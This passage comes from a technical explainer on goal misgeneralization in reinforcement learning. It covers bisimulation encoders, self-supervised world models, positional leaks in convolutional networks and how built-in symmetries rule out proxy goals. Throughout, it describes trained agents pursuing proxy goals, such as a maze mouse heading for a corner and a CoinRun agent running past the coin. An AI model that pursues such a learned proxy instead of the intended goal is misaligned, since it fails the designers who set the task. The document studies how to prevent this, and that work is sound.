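where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards, γ is the discount factor, and W measures how far apart the predicted distributions of the next codes are. Two pictures that look completely different receive the same code if they have equal rewards and equal futures.

The method ignores distractions, as intended. On simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds, an agent that learned by reconstructing images generally did best, but when Zhang and colleagues put natural videos in the background, the bisimulation agent did substantially better. In a driving simulator it covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from pixels. An encoder trained for walking also worked for standing and running. But Zhang and colleagues expect such an encoder to be useless for picking up objects, because objects didn't affect the reward for walking and the encoder would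 therefore leave them out. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) raises the same problem and proposes learning representations from what the agent can influence, without any reward.

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, applied bisimulation to a complete world model. They started from Dreamer, an agent whose latent states must contain enough information to reconstruct the image, and replaced the reconstruction with a comparison between two predictors. Both predict the next latent state from the current latent state and the action, but the second also receives the full history of observations. If the second predicts better, the latent state has lost relevant information, and training pushes the encoder to keep it. On a suite of control tasks with distracting backgrounds,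 their agent had the highest average return. Its latent states also reflected symmetries of the dynamics, such as rotations, that the researchers had not built in.

### A corridor with the coin at the end

An example shows what such an encoder can lose. An agent can step left or right in a corridor that has a wall at its right end and extends infinitely to the left. Reaching a coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In every training level, the coin is on the last square before the wall, but the wall's position on the screen and the agent's starting square vary.

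Let d be the number of steps from the agent to the last square, and suppose the encoder outputs only d. A step to the right from d = 1 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and it lowers d by 1 if it is to the right or raises d by 1 if it is to the left. All training situations with the same d therefore have the same rewards and futures, so distance to the wall is an exact bisimulation of the training levels, even though the encoder never uses the coin.

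In two levels, the last square is five steps to the agent's right. The coin is on that square in the first level and three steps to the agent's left in the second. The code is 5 in both, so a policy that reads only the code must act the same way in both, even though heading for the wall is wrong in the second.

Correcting the reward doesn't solve the problem if the encoder stays the same. Suppose the designer freezes the encoder and retrains the policy on equal numbers of the two levels. A deterministic policy without memory must go the same way every time it receives code 5. Going right misses the coin in the second level and going left misses it in the first, so the policy fails in half the episodes however long it trains. A learned abstraction can therefore keep a proxy goal in place despite new rewards, while a policy that merely prefers the wall can still learn from them.

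A built-in symmetry doesn't have to cause this loss. Equivariant MuZero's encoder can keep the entire picture in each of its four arrays, and the symmetry only determines how the arrays move when the maze rotates.

Bisimulation doesn't force it either. The distance to the coin, counted as negative when the coin is on the left, also satisfies the definition in training, where it always equals d. An encoder that outputs this distance has kept the coin and discarded the wall, which fixes the intended goal. A code containing both distances also satisfies the definition. Freed and colleagues note that even an encoder that keeps the whole history meets their conditions, and that the pressure to discard information comes from the code's limited capacity. If there is room for only one distance, inductive bias determines which one the encoder keeps, and a large wall may be easier to detect than a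 small coin.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a bisimulation keeps exactly the variables that influence current and future rewards, and they conclude that it is robust to spurious correlations. The theorem applies to a bisimulation of the whole MDP, which includes levels with the coin elsewhere. A training algorithm has only its data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learned representation will keep the coin. Freed and colleagues' proof that the encoder learns a bisimulation explicitly assumes, among other things, that the data cover all histories and actions, and data in which the coin is always beside the wall don't meet that assumption.

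A learned MDP homomorphism can merge still more situations because it can also map different actions to the same abstract action. Suppose the training levels also include mirrored corridors, with the wall and coin at the left end. A homomorphism can give both kinds of corridor the code d and treat "step towards the wall" as a single action. The model would then have learned the left–right reflection from training, and its abstraction would have the correct symmetry but would not represent the coin.

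### Self-supervision and the missing coin

MuZero trains its latent states to predict rewards, values and promising actions, so its loss gives no direct incentive to represent anything else. One reply to the corridor example is to add a self-supervised loss, which trains the model to predict aspects of its observations that have nothing to do with reward. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tests three such losses on the 16 Procgen games. The first trains the model to reconstruct the image. The second, a contrastive loss, trains it to tell frames that are close in time from unrelated ones. The third trains it to predict its own future latent states. The table gives average scores on unseen levels after training on 500 levels of each game, where 1 is the maximum.

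| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Q-learning without a world model | 0.36 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.64 |

Anand and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the image from the latent states, which showed what information the states contained. In Chaser, the ordinary MuZero's latent states recorded the exact position of the player's character only for the current step. With the reconstruction loss, the model could also predict the position several steps ahead. So a model trained on rewards alone can lose information about even an object that matters to the task, and self-supervision can preserve it. If the loss averages the error over all pixels, a decoder can do well while getting the hardest ones wrong, so Anand and colleagues added a penalty for the single worst pixel. With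 only the averaged loss, the model could easily lose a small object such as a coin.

But reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the code will include the coin in the corridor. The coin is always beside the wall in training, so a decoder can reconstruct every training picture perfectly from the positions of the agent and the wall alone. Self-prediction is even less likely to preserve information about the coin, because d and the action already determine the next value of d. Reconstruction requires the code to include the coin's position only if that position can't be inferred from the rest of the picture. The mazes that Mini and colleagues studied met this condition, since the cheese could be anywhere in a 5×5 region during training. Variety also mattered in the Procgen experiments, where self-supervision hardly improved the scores with only 10 training levels but helped considerably with 100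 or more.

Videos without rewards could supply the variety. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned the effects of actions in Minecraft from a small amount of data and most of its other knowledge from unlabelled videos. A model trained to predict videos of corridors with coins in many places would have to represent the coin. However, its reward head can learn only from steps with recorded rewards. If those steps all come from levels with the coin at the end, the distance to the wall predicts the rewards as well as the distance to the coin does. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied shows that a network can represent the cheese and still often send the mouse to the corner.

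An error in the reward head matters even more if the agent trains inside the world model. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) reports such experiments on Procgen games, including CoinRun and Maze. The experimenters trained a world model and a reward predictor on recordings from 200 levels of each game, froze both, and trained the agent on imagined episodes. If the coin is at the end of the level in all the recordings, the predictor may learn to reward reaching the wall. It would then do so in every imagined episode, even those with the coin elsewhere, and further training would reinforce the proxy.

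Keeping the coin in the latent state should at least make a wrong goal easier to correct. The designer could retrain the reward head on some levels with the coin elsewhere and leave the encoder alone, which is impossible if the code is d. The evidence doesn't show that self-supervision makes new rewards easier to learn in general. Anand and colleagues trained agents on sets of robot-arm tasks and tested them on tasks with new reward functions. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 26.5% of attempts at the new ones without reconstruction and 25.0% with it. After 45 tasks, the figures were 17.7% and 18.5%. Reconstruction also gave no clear advantage when the agents trained further on the new tasks. Anand and colleagues suggest that the agents' main difficulty may have been discovering the new reward, which a better representation of the scene does not reveal.

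## Where the symmetry of real networks leaks

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. When an object moves, the layer's response moves with it, which is why convolutional networks are known for translation symmetry. The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues had 15 convolutional layers, yet they still learned to go to one particular corner. This is partly because padding, striding and flattening all let information about absolute position back into the network. The maze explains the rest, since its walls show where the corner is even to a perfectly symmetric network.

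### Zero padding in a row of cells

At the edge of a picture, a filter reaches past the last pixel, and most networks fill the missing cells with zeros. Take a row of five cells and a three-cell filter with weight 0 on the left neighbour, 0 on the cell itself and 1 on the right neighbour. The filter copies each cell's right neighbour. With an object (a 1) in cell 4, the row and the output are

0 0 0 1 0 → 0 0 1 0 0.

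With the object in cell 1, they are

1 0 0 0 0 → 0 0 0 0 0,

because the response would fall on a cell to the left of the row, which doesn't exist. Suppose the next step keeps only the largest output, which ought to discard all information about place. It returns 1 for the object in cell 4 and 0 for the object in cell 1, so the network can tell the left end from the rest of the row. Circular padding, which joins the two ends of the row, prevents this. The response to cell 1 then appears in cell 5, and the largest output is 1 in both cases.

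Further layers carry the mark of the border inwards. Here is a uniform row of seven cells after each of three layers with the filter weights 1, 1, 1 and zero padding:

| Layer | Output |
|---|---|
| Input | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 1 | 2 3 3 3 3 3 2 |
| 2 | 5 8 9 9 9 8 5 |
| 3 | 13 22 26 27 26 22 13 |

After three layers, every cell's value gives its distance from the nearer end. A lopsided filter also distinguishes left from right. With weights 1, 1, 0, the third layer outputs 1 4 7 8 8 8 8. A black row is all zeros, so at first it matches the padding. But layers usually add a constant to their outputs, so from the second layer on, the row differs from the padding.

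Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that networks learn to exploit this. A single layer with one 5×5 filter, followed by a global maximum, learned to tell perfectly whether a patch was at the top left or the bottom right of a picture. They then placed photographs in opposite corners of a black square and surrounded the square with wider and wider black borders. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, could still tell the two places apart when they were 128 pixels from the edge of the image. In a standard 224-pixel photograph, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from the nearest edge.

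Another of their experiments resembles the corner maze. The network had to classify pictures by whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In training, pairs with red on the left were always near the top of the picture and pairs with green on the left were always near the bottom, so height predicted the answer just as well as order did. One test set kept this arrangement and another swapped the heights. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

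| Border handling | Heights as in training | Heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

A network that had lost its skill and was guessing between two answers would score about 50%. This one scored 0.2% because it recognized the height almost every time and answered accordingly, much as the mouse goes competently to the corner. Full padding adds enough zeros for every part of the filter to pass over every cell, so no response is lost at the edge. With full or circular padding, height had no effect on accuracy, but the networks did worse on the familiar arrangement. Circular padding reduced accuracy the most, probably because on a ring each block is both to the left and to the right of the other.

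### Position in trained networks

In that experiment, training rewarded the use of location. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) looked for location information in ordinary image classifiers. They froze each network and trained a small module to predict every pixel's horizontal position from the network's activations. The predictions had a correlation with the true positions of 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 for a module given only the pixels. On plain white images the correlations were 0.87 and 0.99, so the position information did not come from the contents of the photographs. Removing the zero padding from VGG-16 lowered its correlation from 0.74 to 0.38.

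Whether a network uses this information depends on its training data. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, studied networks that generate pictures by removing noise. They derived what an ideal network would produce if it could use each pixel's exact location, and if it could use only nearby borders to locate a pixel. They compared these predictions with a trained network whose units took input from the whole picture. On three datasets, the network behaved as if it located pixels only by nearby borders. On a set of faces, where eyes and mouths stay in the same places, it behaved as if it used every pixel's exact location. The corner maze is more like the faces, because the cheese stays in one place.

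### Striding and flattening

Many networks shrink the picture as they process it by keeping only every second cell, which is called striding. Keeping cells 1, 3 and 5 of a six-cell row gives

0 0 5 0 0 0 → 0 5 0.

If the object moves one cell to the right, it disappears:

0 0 0 5 0 0 → 0 0 0.

Taking the maximum of each pair of cells instead keeps the object, but its position in the output stays the same for one shift and changes at the next. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes an exact fix, which is to keep either the odd cells or the even cells, whichever set has the larger norm. Both rows above then give 0 5 0. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces this fixed rule with a learned one.

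The maze agents use a network from the Impala-CNN family, which halves the picture's width and height three times, from 64×64 to 8×8. Even away from the borders, only a shift by a multiple of eight pixels is guaranteed to shift the 8×8 grid without otherwise changing it. A square in the largest mazes is about 2.6 pixels wide, so moving the scene by one square does not meet this condition.

After the last convolution, the network flattens its 8×8 maps into one list, which feeds a dense layer with a separate weight for every entry. The standard width has 32 maps, so the list has 2,048 numbers, and connecting them to 256 units takes 524,288 weights. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, calculate that this layer holds 83.76% of the network's parameters.

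Flattening the feature maps gives each position its own weights, and training adjusts a weight only when its input is active. Suppose one map responds only to cheese, and the cheese is always at the top right in training. That map's weights for the bottom left then keep their random starting values throughout training. Real maps respond to more than one thing, so some of what the agent learns in one place may carry over to others.

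Trumpp and colleagues replaced the flattening with global average pooling, which reduces each map to its average. Such a network can still steer if one of its maps encodes, at the mouse's position, which way to go. Across the 16 Procgen games, their largest network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest flattening network, with 35% fewer parameters. When they shifted the characters against a fixed background in one game, the action probabilities changed much less than with flattening. They trained on the standard levels, in which the cheese can be anywhere, so their results don't show whether averaging would have changed the goal of a corner-seeking agent.

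Averaging doesn't remove position completely. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed small photographs on a grid and trained networks to predict each photograph's location from the channel averages alone. Accuracy was 100% on 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 grids, but fell to 78.8%, 37.8% and 21.4% respectively when they shuffled the order of the channels. An average hides where a channel was active, but one channel can respond only to objects at the top left and another only to objects at the bottom right, so the averages together can still encode location.

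The other leaks also remain. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues added average pooling to VGG-16, which reduced its average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05. The remaining sensitivity rose and fell periodically with the size of the shift, as expected from striding. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) reports that a small network with zero padding and average pooling but no striding kept the same prediction under one-pixel shifts in 85% of cases.

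### Inside a corner-seeking network

In the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, eleven of the 128 channels in one layer track the cheese. Each channel is a 16×16 map. In channel 55, for example, a patch of positive activity appears where the cheese is and moves with it. A translation-symmetric layer should behave this way, so the agent's preference for one corner must come from elsewhere in the network.

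Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and tried to redirect the agent to a target location by setting a single activation there, in channel 55, to +5.5. They measured success as the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to the target. On 13×13 mazes this averaged 0.647, and editing all eleven channels raised it to 0.695. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. The edits worked less well the further the target was from the route between the bottom left and the top right. When they copied in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead.

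They also built two vectors to add to or subtract from the activations. The cheese vector is the activations in a maze with cheese minus those in the same maze without it. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and in most mazes had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it did nothing. The top-right vector is the activations in a maze altered to have an open path to the extreme top right minus those in the original maze. Adding it drew the agent further into the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the pull. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time produced both effects. The agent's responses to the cheese and to the corner are therefore at least partly separate, and removing one leaves the other in place.

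Position-specific weights in the dense layer would explain why the edits had unequal effects, but so could the visible maze. An open path to the extreme top right strengthened the pull, so the agent was responding to the layout of the walls and not only to a place on the screen. The mazes also vary in size, and padding surrounds the smaller ones, so the maze's corner is not always at the same pixels. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix the size in their version of the task, so the corner stays in one place on the screen.) Sliding a small maze within its padding would help separate the explanations. An agent that uses the walls would follow the maze's corner, while one that uses screen position would keep favouring the same part of the screen.

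### How symmetric trained networks are

Built-in symmetry survives training when every layer preserves it. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) measured networks built for quarter-turn rotations before and after training, and attributes the small remaining errors to rounding. A single non-equivariant component can leave a larger error. *EquiVLA* (2026) adds symmetry under eight rotations to a robot-control model, GR00T N1.5. Over 500 observations, the average error fell from 7.75 to 0.28, and the remaining error came from a pretrained vision network that handles rotated pictures only approximately.

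Networks without built-in symmetry can learn some from data. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) examined hundreds of trained image models and found that transformers, which have no built-in translation symmetry, were often more translation-equivariant than convolutional networks. But the learned symmetry is approximate. According to *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), translation was the hardest symmetry to extend beyond the training range, and errors can compound when several transformations act together.

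Hidden layers are harder to test for symmetry than outputs, because nobody knows in advance how their activations should transform. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) tests whether a layer's activations for a picture determine its activations for a rotated copy, and vice versa. If they don't, the layer is not equivariant, but passing the test doesn't prove that it is. Training on transformed copies usually raised scores on this test but didn't guarantee symmetry. A policy's actions are easier to check, because the designer knows how they should transform.

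A small error is still only weak evidence that a network cannot learn a location proxy. If position changes some activation by only 0.01, a later weight of 100 turns that into a difference of 1, and training will increase the weight if doing so earns reward. Kayhan and van Gemert found that networks with random filters could locate objects only fairly close to the border, while networks trained on the location task could locate them much further from it. An error measured before training, or after training on levels where location is useless, may therefore be smaller than the error after training on the corner maze.

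### Removing the location

If a designer closes all these leaks, the policy becomes exactly shift-symmetric, so shifting the whole scene leaves its action probabilities unchanged. This rules out the goal of going to a fixed place on the screen. Which other goals it rules out depends on what the agent can see.

In the open 5×5 grid from earlier, the mouse starts at the bottom left and the cheese is at the top right in training. Suppose the agent's view is centred on the mouse and wide enough to include the cheese, with no visible walls, no mark on the floor and no difference between floor inside and outside the grid. The view then contains only the cheese's position relative to the mouse. When the mouse passes through the centre in training, the cheese is two squares up and two to the right. In a test level with the cheese in the centre, the cheese is also two up and two to the right of the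 mouse's starting square. The two views are identical, so the agent must do the same in both.

Every other test position matches a training picture in the same way, so a mouse that has learned the best move from every square in training reaches the cheese in all 24 test cases. The four rotations guaranteed success in only one of them when the start was marked on the floor.

If the outer walls are visible, the guarantee no longer holds, because the training and test pictures no longer match. In training, cheese two up and two to the right always had the corner directly behind it, but in the test it has open floor behind it. The goal "go to where the top wall meets the right wall" earns full reward in training, and it is exactly shift-symmetric because the corner moves with the scene. A filter that responds to floor with a wall above it and a wall to its right can find such a corner anywhere,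 without relying on padding.

A real maze agent has to see walls to find its way. A designer can limit its view to a few squares around the mouse, so that the outer corner looks like the many inner corners until the mouse is close to it. But this usually hides the cheese too, so a memoryless agent must choose its moves from the nearby walls alone. In the training levels of the corner maze, heading up and to the right is a good default. A narrow view can therefore replace a location proxy (the corner) with a directional one (up and to the right).

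Experiments do support the idea that centred views improve an agent's skill. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) compared a fixed view of a 9×9 grid with a 5×5 view centred on the agent. The centred view made the training task harder to learn but significantly improved performance on new tasks. In control experiments, merely hiding part of the grid didn't improve performance as much. *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020) likewise found that agents with local, centred views generalized much better, even after training on only five environments.

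A centred view did not prevent goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. The game keeps the agent in the middle of the picture, as Trumpp and colleagues note in their list of Procgen games, but the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained still ran right, past the coin. Even exact translation symmetry permits the rule "always go right", because shifting a scene never turns right into left.

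## When the imposed symmetry is false

A designer can build in a symmetry that the task doesn't have. For example, if a robot has to put red objects on the left, a network equivariant to left–right reflection cannot learn the intended goal. The designer can notice this during training only if the training data contradict the symmetry.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Wang and colleagues distinguished three relations between a network's symmetry and its task in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*. A follow-up by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, defines them for each data point separately. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x, and f(x) the right answer for it. For an input x that occurs in the data and a transformation g, the network's equivariance is

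- correct if gx also occurs and f(gx) = g f(x)
- incorrect if gx also occurs but f(gx) ≠ g f(x)
- extrinsic if gx never occurs, so that p(gx) = 0.

A network that names digits might be built to give the same answer when the picture is turned upside down. This symmetry is correct for 0, which still looks like 0, incorrect for 6, which becomes 9, and extrinsic for 4, because nobody writes an upside-down 4.

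In the corner maze, left–right reflection is extrinsic throughout training, so imposing it can rule out "go to the top right" without reducing training reward.

Whether a symmetry is correct, incorrect or extrinsic depends on which inputs occur. The 2023 paper assumes that the same inputs occur in training and testing, but goal misgeneralization arises when they change. So a symmetry that is extrinsic in training may be correct or incorrect in deployment.

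*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes asymmetric data from an asymmetric task. Photographs usually show coffee mugs with the handle at the side, so the data are asymmetric, but the task of recognizing a mug is symmetric because an upside-down mug is still a mug. Similarly, the corner maze has asymmetric data, but its rewarded task, reaching the cheese, is symmetric.

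They also propose a way to test whether data are asymmetric. They apply a random transformation from the group to each input in half of the data, then train a classifier to tell this half from the untouched half. If the data are symmetric, the classifier can do no better than chance, which is 50%. If only one member of each orbit ever occurs, the best possible accuracy is 1 − 1/(2|G|), because one in |G| of the random transformations is the identity, which changes nothing. For handwritten digits and the four quarter-turns this limit is 87.5%, and the trained classifier came close to it. For the corner maze and one reflection it would be 75%. A designer can learn from such a result that the symmetry is extrinsic, but not what the right answers on the missing inputs would be.

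### What an incorrect symmetry costs

An invariant classifier has to give every member of an orbit the same label. If the true labels differ, it does best by choosing the label that covers most of the orbit's probability, and it gets the rest wrong. The unavoidable error on one orbit is

k = min over labels y of Σ p(z), summed over members z of the orbit with f(z) ≠ y.

Wang and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that the classifier's error rate is at least the sum of k over all orbits, and that a sufficiently flexible network can achieve this minimum. Their smallest example has four points and a transformation that swaps them in pairs. In one pair, x₀ and x₁ have different labels and occur with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4. The other pair causes no conflict. The classifier has to give x₀ and x₁ the same label, so it does best to choose the label of x₁, and its minimum error rate is 0.3 however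 much data it trains on.

A similar result holds for a network that predicts a number, such as a critic or a reward head. The invariant prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the true values over the orbit, weighted by how often each member occurs. The remaining error is the variance of the true values around this average.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested an earlier version of the classification bound on pictures of three toy ducks. The network saw two pictures, the second with the ducks turned by a multiple of 45 degrees, and had to name the angle. Turning both pictures together leaves the answer unchanged, so they built this invariance into the network. Then they made it false by reversing the sign of the angle whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Two of the eight answers, 0 and 180 degrees, stay the same when the sign is reversed. For the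 other six, half of each orbit has one label and half has its opposite. The invariant network's best possible accuracy is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. The trained network matched this limit, and an ordinary network did better.

The bound can be slightly too high when real inputs don't form exact orbits. A network invariant to all rotations and reflections of the square should confuse printed 6s and 9s, which gives a predicted minimum error of 10%. In the 2023 experiments the actual error was 7.5%, probably because a turned 9 doesn't look exactly like a 6 in some fonts. An ordinary network's error was 3.4%.

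The 2023 paper also applies the bound to a simulated robot arm that learned by imitating demonstrations. In one task, it had to stack a green triangle on a blue cube, and in another it had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The policy was equivariant under left–right reflection, which is correct for stacking and incorrect for sorting. If this policy pushes the red cube to the left in one scene, it must push it to the right in the mirrored scene, so it can succeed at sorting at most half the time. When a fraction c of the tasks is stacking, the success rate is at most

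c + (1 − c)/2 = 0.5 + 0.5c.

The symmetric policy's success rate stayed close to this limit as the experimenters varied c, while that of an ordinary policy hardly changed.

An imposed symmetry that conflicts with the task can also keep an agent from learning much at all. In a 2022 experiment on robot arms trained by reinforcement learning, the environment randomly flipped the camera image horizontally, vertically, both ways or not at all at every step. The correct movement stayed the same regardless of the flip, but an equivariant actor had to flip its movement along with the image. It barely learned, while an ordinary agent still found a useful policy.

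### Extrinsic symmetries can help or hurt

An extrinsic symmetry never contradicts the data, and in the 2022 experiments it usually helped. Wang and colleagues trained robot arms on five tasks, such as picking up a block and opening a drawer, with a camera that looked at the table from an angle. Turning the objects on the table doesn't simply rotate the camera's picture, because near things look larger than distant ones. This camera would never take the rotated picture. Even so, an agent with built-in symmetry under rotations and reflections of the picture did better than all the baselines. Its performance dropped as the camera moved from directly overhead to a shallow angle, especially between 30 and 15 degrees above the table.

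On seven simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum, the symmetric agent also learned faster than the ordinary one. The checkered floor and background stars made its symmetry extrinsic. In these cases, the symmetry of the picture roughly matches a true symmetry of the objects, which may be why it helps. In the duck task, adding rotated pictures to an ordinary network's training data improved the network nearly as much as building in the symmetry did.

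The 2023 paper shows that an extrinsic symmetry can also make a task harder. For example, suppose four points in three-dimensional space have labels that depend only on whether the third coordinate is positive or negative, so a flat plane separates the two labels. If the network must ignore the sign of the third coordinate, a linear classifier can use only the first two coordinates, where the points form a square and opposite corners share a label. No straight line separates these labels, so the classifier gets at most three points right. Yet no two points are mirror images of each other, so the data contain no violation of the symmetry.

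Wang and colleagues found the same effect in a second version of the sorting task, in which the two sides of the table were different shades of grey. They divided the grey scale into ten numbered bands and drew the left side's shade from the odd-numbered bands and the right side's from the even-numbered ones. The mirror image of a scene never occurs, because the shades would be on the wrong sides. A reflection-equivariant policy can solve this task perfectly by pushing the red cube towards the side whose shade comes from an odd-numbered band. But this rule is hard to learn, and the reflection-equivariant policy succeeded in only 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary policy.

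Lawrence and colleagues found similarly mixed results on standard datasets. On ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes in standard orientations, an ordinary network was 78% accurate, but averaging its outputs over random rotations lowered this to 62%. On two datasets of molecules, which also have strongly preferred orientations, built-in symmetry usually helped or did little harm. The effect seems to depend partly on whether orientation helps to predict the answer, as it does for ModelNet40.

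They also prove, for a linear model, that making a network invariant can increase its error even when the true answer is invariant. This can happen when a feature that isn't invariant is strongly correlated with one that is, because the symmetry stops the network from using the first as a proxy for the second. In the corner maze, the top right corner is a non-invariant feature correlated with the cheese. A lower score on the training distribution may therefore mean that the network has lost a proxy the designer wanted to remove, and doesn't prove that the symmetry is harmful.

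### How a small mismatch spreads

When an agent makes many decisions in a row, an error in one place can affect its estimates everywhere. Chang and colleagues analyse this by comparing the true MDP with a symmetric one, which they obtain by averaging over the group:

R_E(s, a) = the average of R(gs, ga) over all g in G

P_E(s′ | s, a) = the average of P(gs′ | gs, ga) over all g in G.

Let ε_R be the difference between R and R_E at some state and action. Let ε_P be the total variation distance between P and P_E there, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any set of next states. Let V_max be the largest absolute value a state can have.

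Suppose we use the averaged MDP in place of the true one for a single step of the Bellman equation. The reward changes by ε_R, and the average value of the next state changes by at most 2V_max ε_P. The one-step error is therefore at most

δ = ε_R + 2γV_max ε_P.

Now let D be the largest difference between the optimal Q-values of the two MDPs. The error in the current step contributes at most max δ to this difference, and errors in later values contribute at most γD. So D ≤ max δ + γD, which gives

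D ≤ max δ / (1 − γ).

For example, let γ be 0.9 and let rewards lie between −1 and 1, so that V_max is 10. If ε_R = 0.1 and ε_P = 0.05, then

δ = 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 × 10 × 0.05 = 1

D ≤ 1 / 0.1 = 10.

The mismatch in transitions accounts for nine tenths of this gap, although it affects only 5% of the probability. A gap of 10 is as large as the highest possible value, so the guarantee is very weak. Because the bound uses the largest δ, one bad state-action pair is enough to make it this weak.

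The actual gap may be much smaller. The bound also compares two ideal MDPs, not two trained agents. In practice, a network that fits an invariant Q-function averages over the situations in its data, weighted by how often they occur, rather than evenly over the group.

Chang and colleagues tested the problem on a 15×15 grid with rotation symmetry. The agent received only its own coordinates and the goal's, so it could not see the obstacles, which were at fixed positions. The symmetry is correct when there are no obstacles. When there are, rotating the agent and the goal leaves the obstacles in place, so a free path may become blocked. As the researchers added up to 40 obstacles, a strictly equivariant agent's return fell much faster than an ordinary agent's. In a separate illustration, the errors were largest around the obstacles and spread into the surrounding squares, where the equivariant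 agent made poor moves.

The kind of symmetry here depends on what the agent sees. If the input also showed the obstacles, rotating it would produce a layout that this grid never has. The symmetry would then be extrinsic, and the data would no longer contradict it.

In another version, half of the obstacles became squares that the agent could cross for a penalty of 0.5. This breaks the reward's symmetry without changing the transitions for those squares.

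The difference was largest on a simulated UR5e robot arm, which had to bring its hand to a given position and orientation. Collisions, contact with the floor and awkward joint positions break the rotation symmetry in this task, and the strictly equivariant agent became unstable or failed to learn. On Fetch Reach, a simpler arm task in which the hand always points down, the strictly equivariant agent did about as well as the best of the others.

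### Relaxing the symmetry everywhere

One remedy is to let the network depart slightly from the symmetry. In *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021) add an unconstrained part to each symmetric part of a network and make training favour the symmetric one. They used this for simulated walking robots, where contact forces and rewards for moving in one direction break the symmetry. Their agent outperformed ordinary ones.

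In *Approximate Equivariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) prove that if a symmetry holds approximately for an MDP's rewards and transitions, it also holds approximately for the optimal Q-function. They therefore use layers that combine several symmetric filters with adjustable weights. A layer is exactly equivariant if its weights are the same for every transformation in the group, but training can make them differ where the task requires it.

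They compared the three kinds of agent on control tasks in their original form and on versions changed to break the symmetry. The table gives the total reward of the best policy from each method, averaged over 50 episodes.

| Task | Relaxed | Strictly equivariant | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, original | 389 | 522 | 309 |
| Acrobot, tilted gravity | 471 | 382 | 358 |
| Cartpole, original | 876 | 881 | 881 |
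| Cartpole, some actions repeated | 859 | 749 | 855 |
| Reacher, original | 903 | 950 | 519 |
| Reacher, some actions reversed | 757 | 707 | 243 |

The relaxed agent did best on all three modified tasks, though on Reacher its lead over the strictly equivariant agent was within the margin of error. On the original Acrobot task, the strict agent had a clear advantage. On the modified Reacher and Acrobot tasks, the strict agent did better than an agent with no built-in symmetry, even though the symmetry imposed on it was partly false. Park and colleagues suggest that on Reacher the agent may have been able to infer from three successive frames where the actions were reversed, which would make the symmetry extrinsic.

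Whether a slightly false symmetry is worth keeping also depends on the amount of data. Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, work this out for linear networks whose input is a ring of d numbers. The symmetric network has d weights and the unconstrained one d². If the true function departs from the symmetry by ε and the noise has standard deviation σ, the symmetric network is better up to about

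n* = σ²d(d − 1) / ε²

training examples. With d = 12 and σ = 0.5, this is 3,300 examples for ε = 0.1 and 206 for ε = 0.4. In simulations, the crossover came at 3,357 and 224.

The formula assumes that the inputs vary in every direction, so that enough data will expose the violation. The crossover would never happen in the corner maze, because the symmetry there is extrinsic.

Relaxing the symmetry also weakens the exclusion, because a relaxed network can again represent "go to the top right". Park and colleagues cite a proof that layers like theirs stay exactly equivariant if they start that way and the training data are symmetric, but the corner maze's levels are not symmetric. A penalty on asymmetry, like that of Finzi and colleagues, could still favour a symmetric policy, since asymmetry earns no extra reward in those levels, but it would not rule out an asymmetric one.

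### Switching the symmetry off in places

Chang and colleagues argue that relaxing the symmetry everywhere loses its benefits where it holds. Their agent has a symmetric critic, an ordinary critic, and a gate that chooses between them for each state and action. The actor has a similar gate that depends only on the state.

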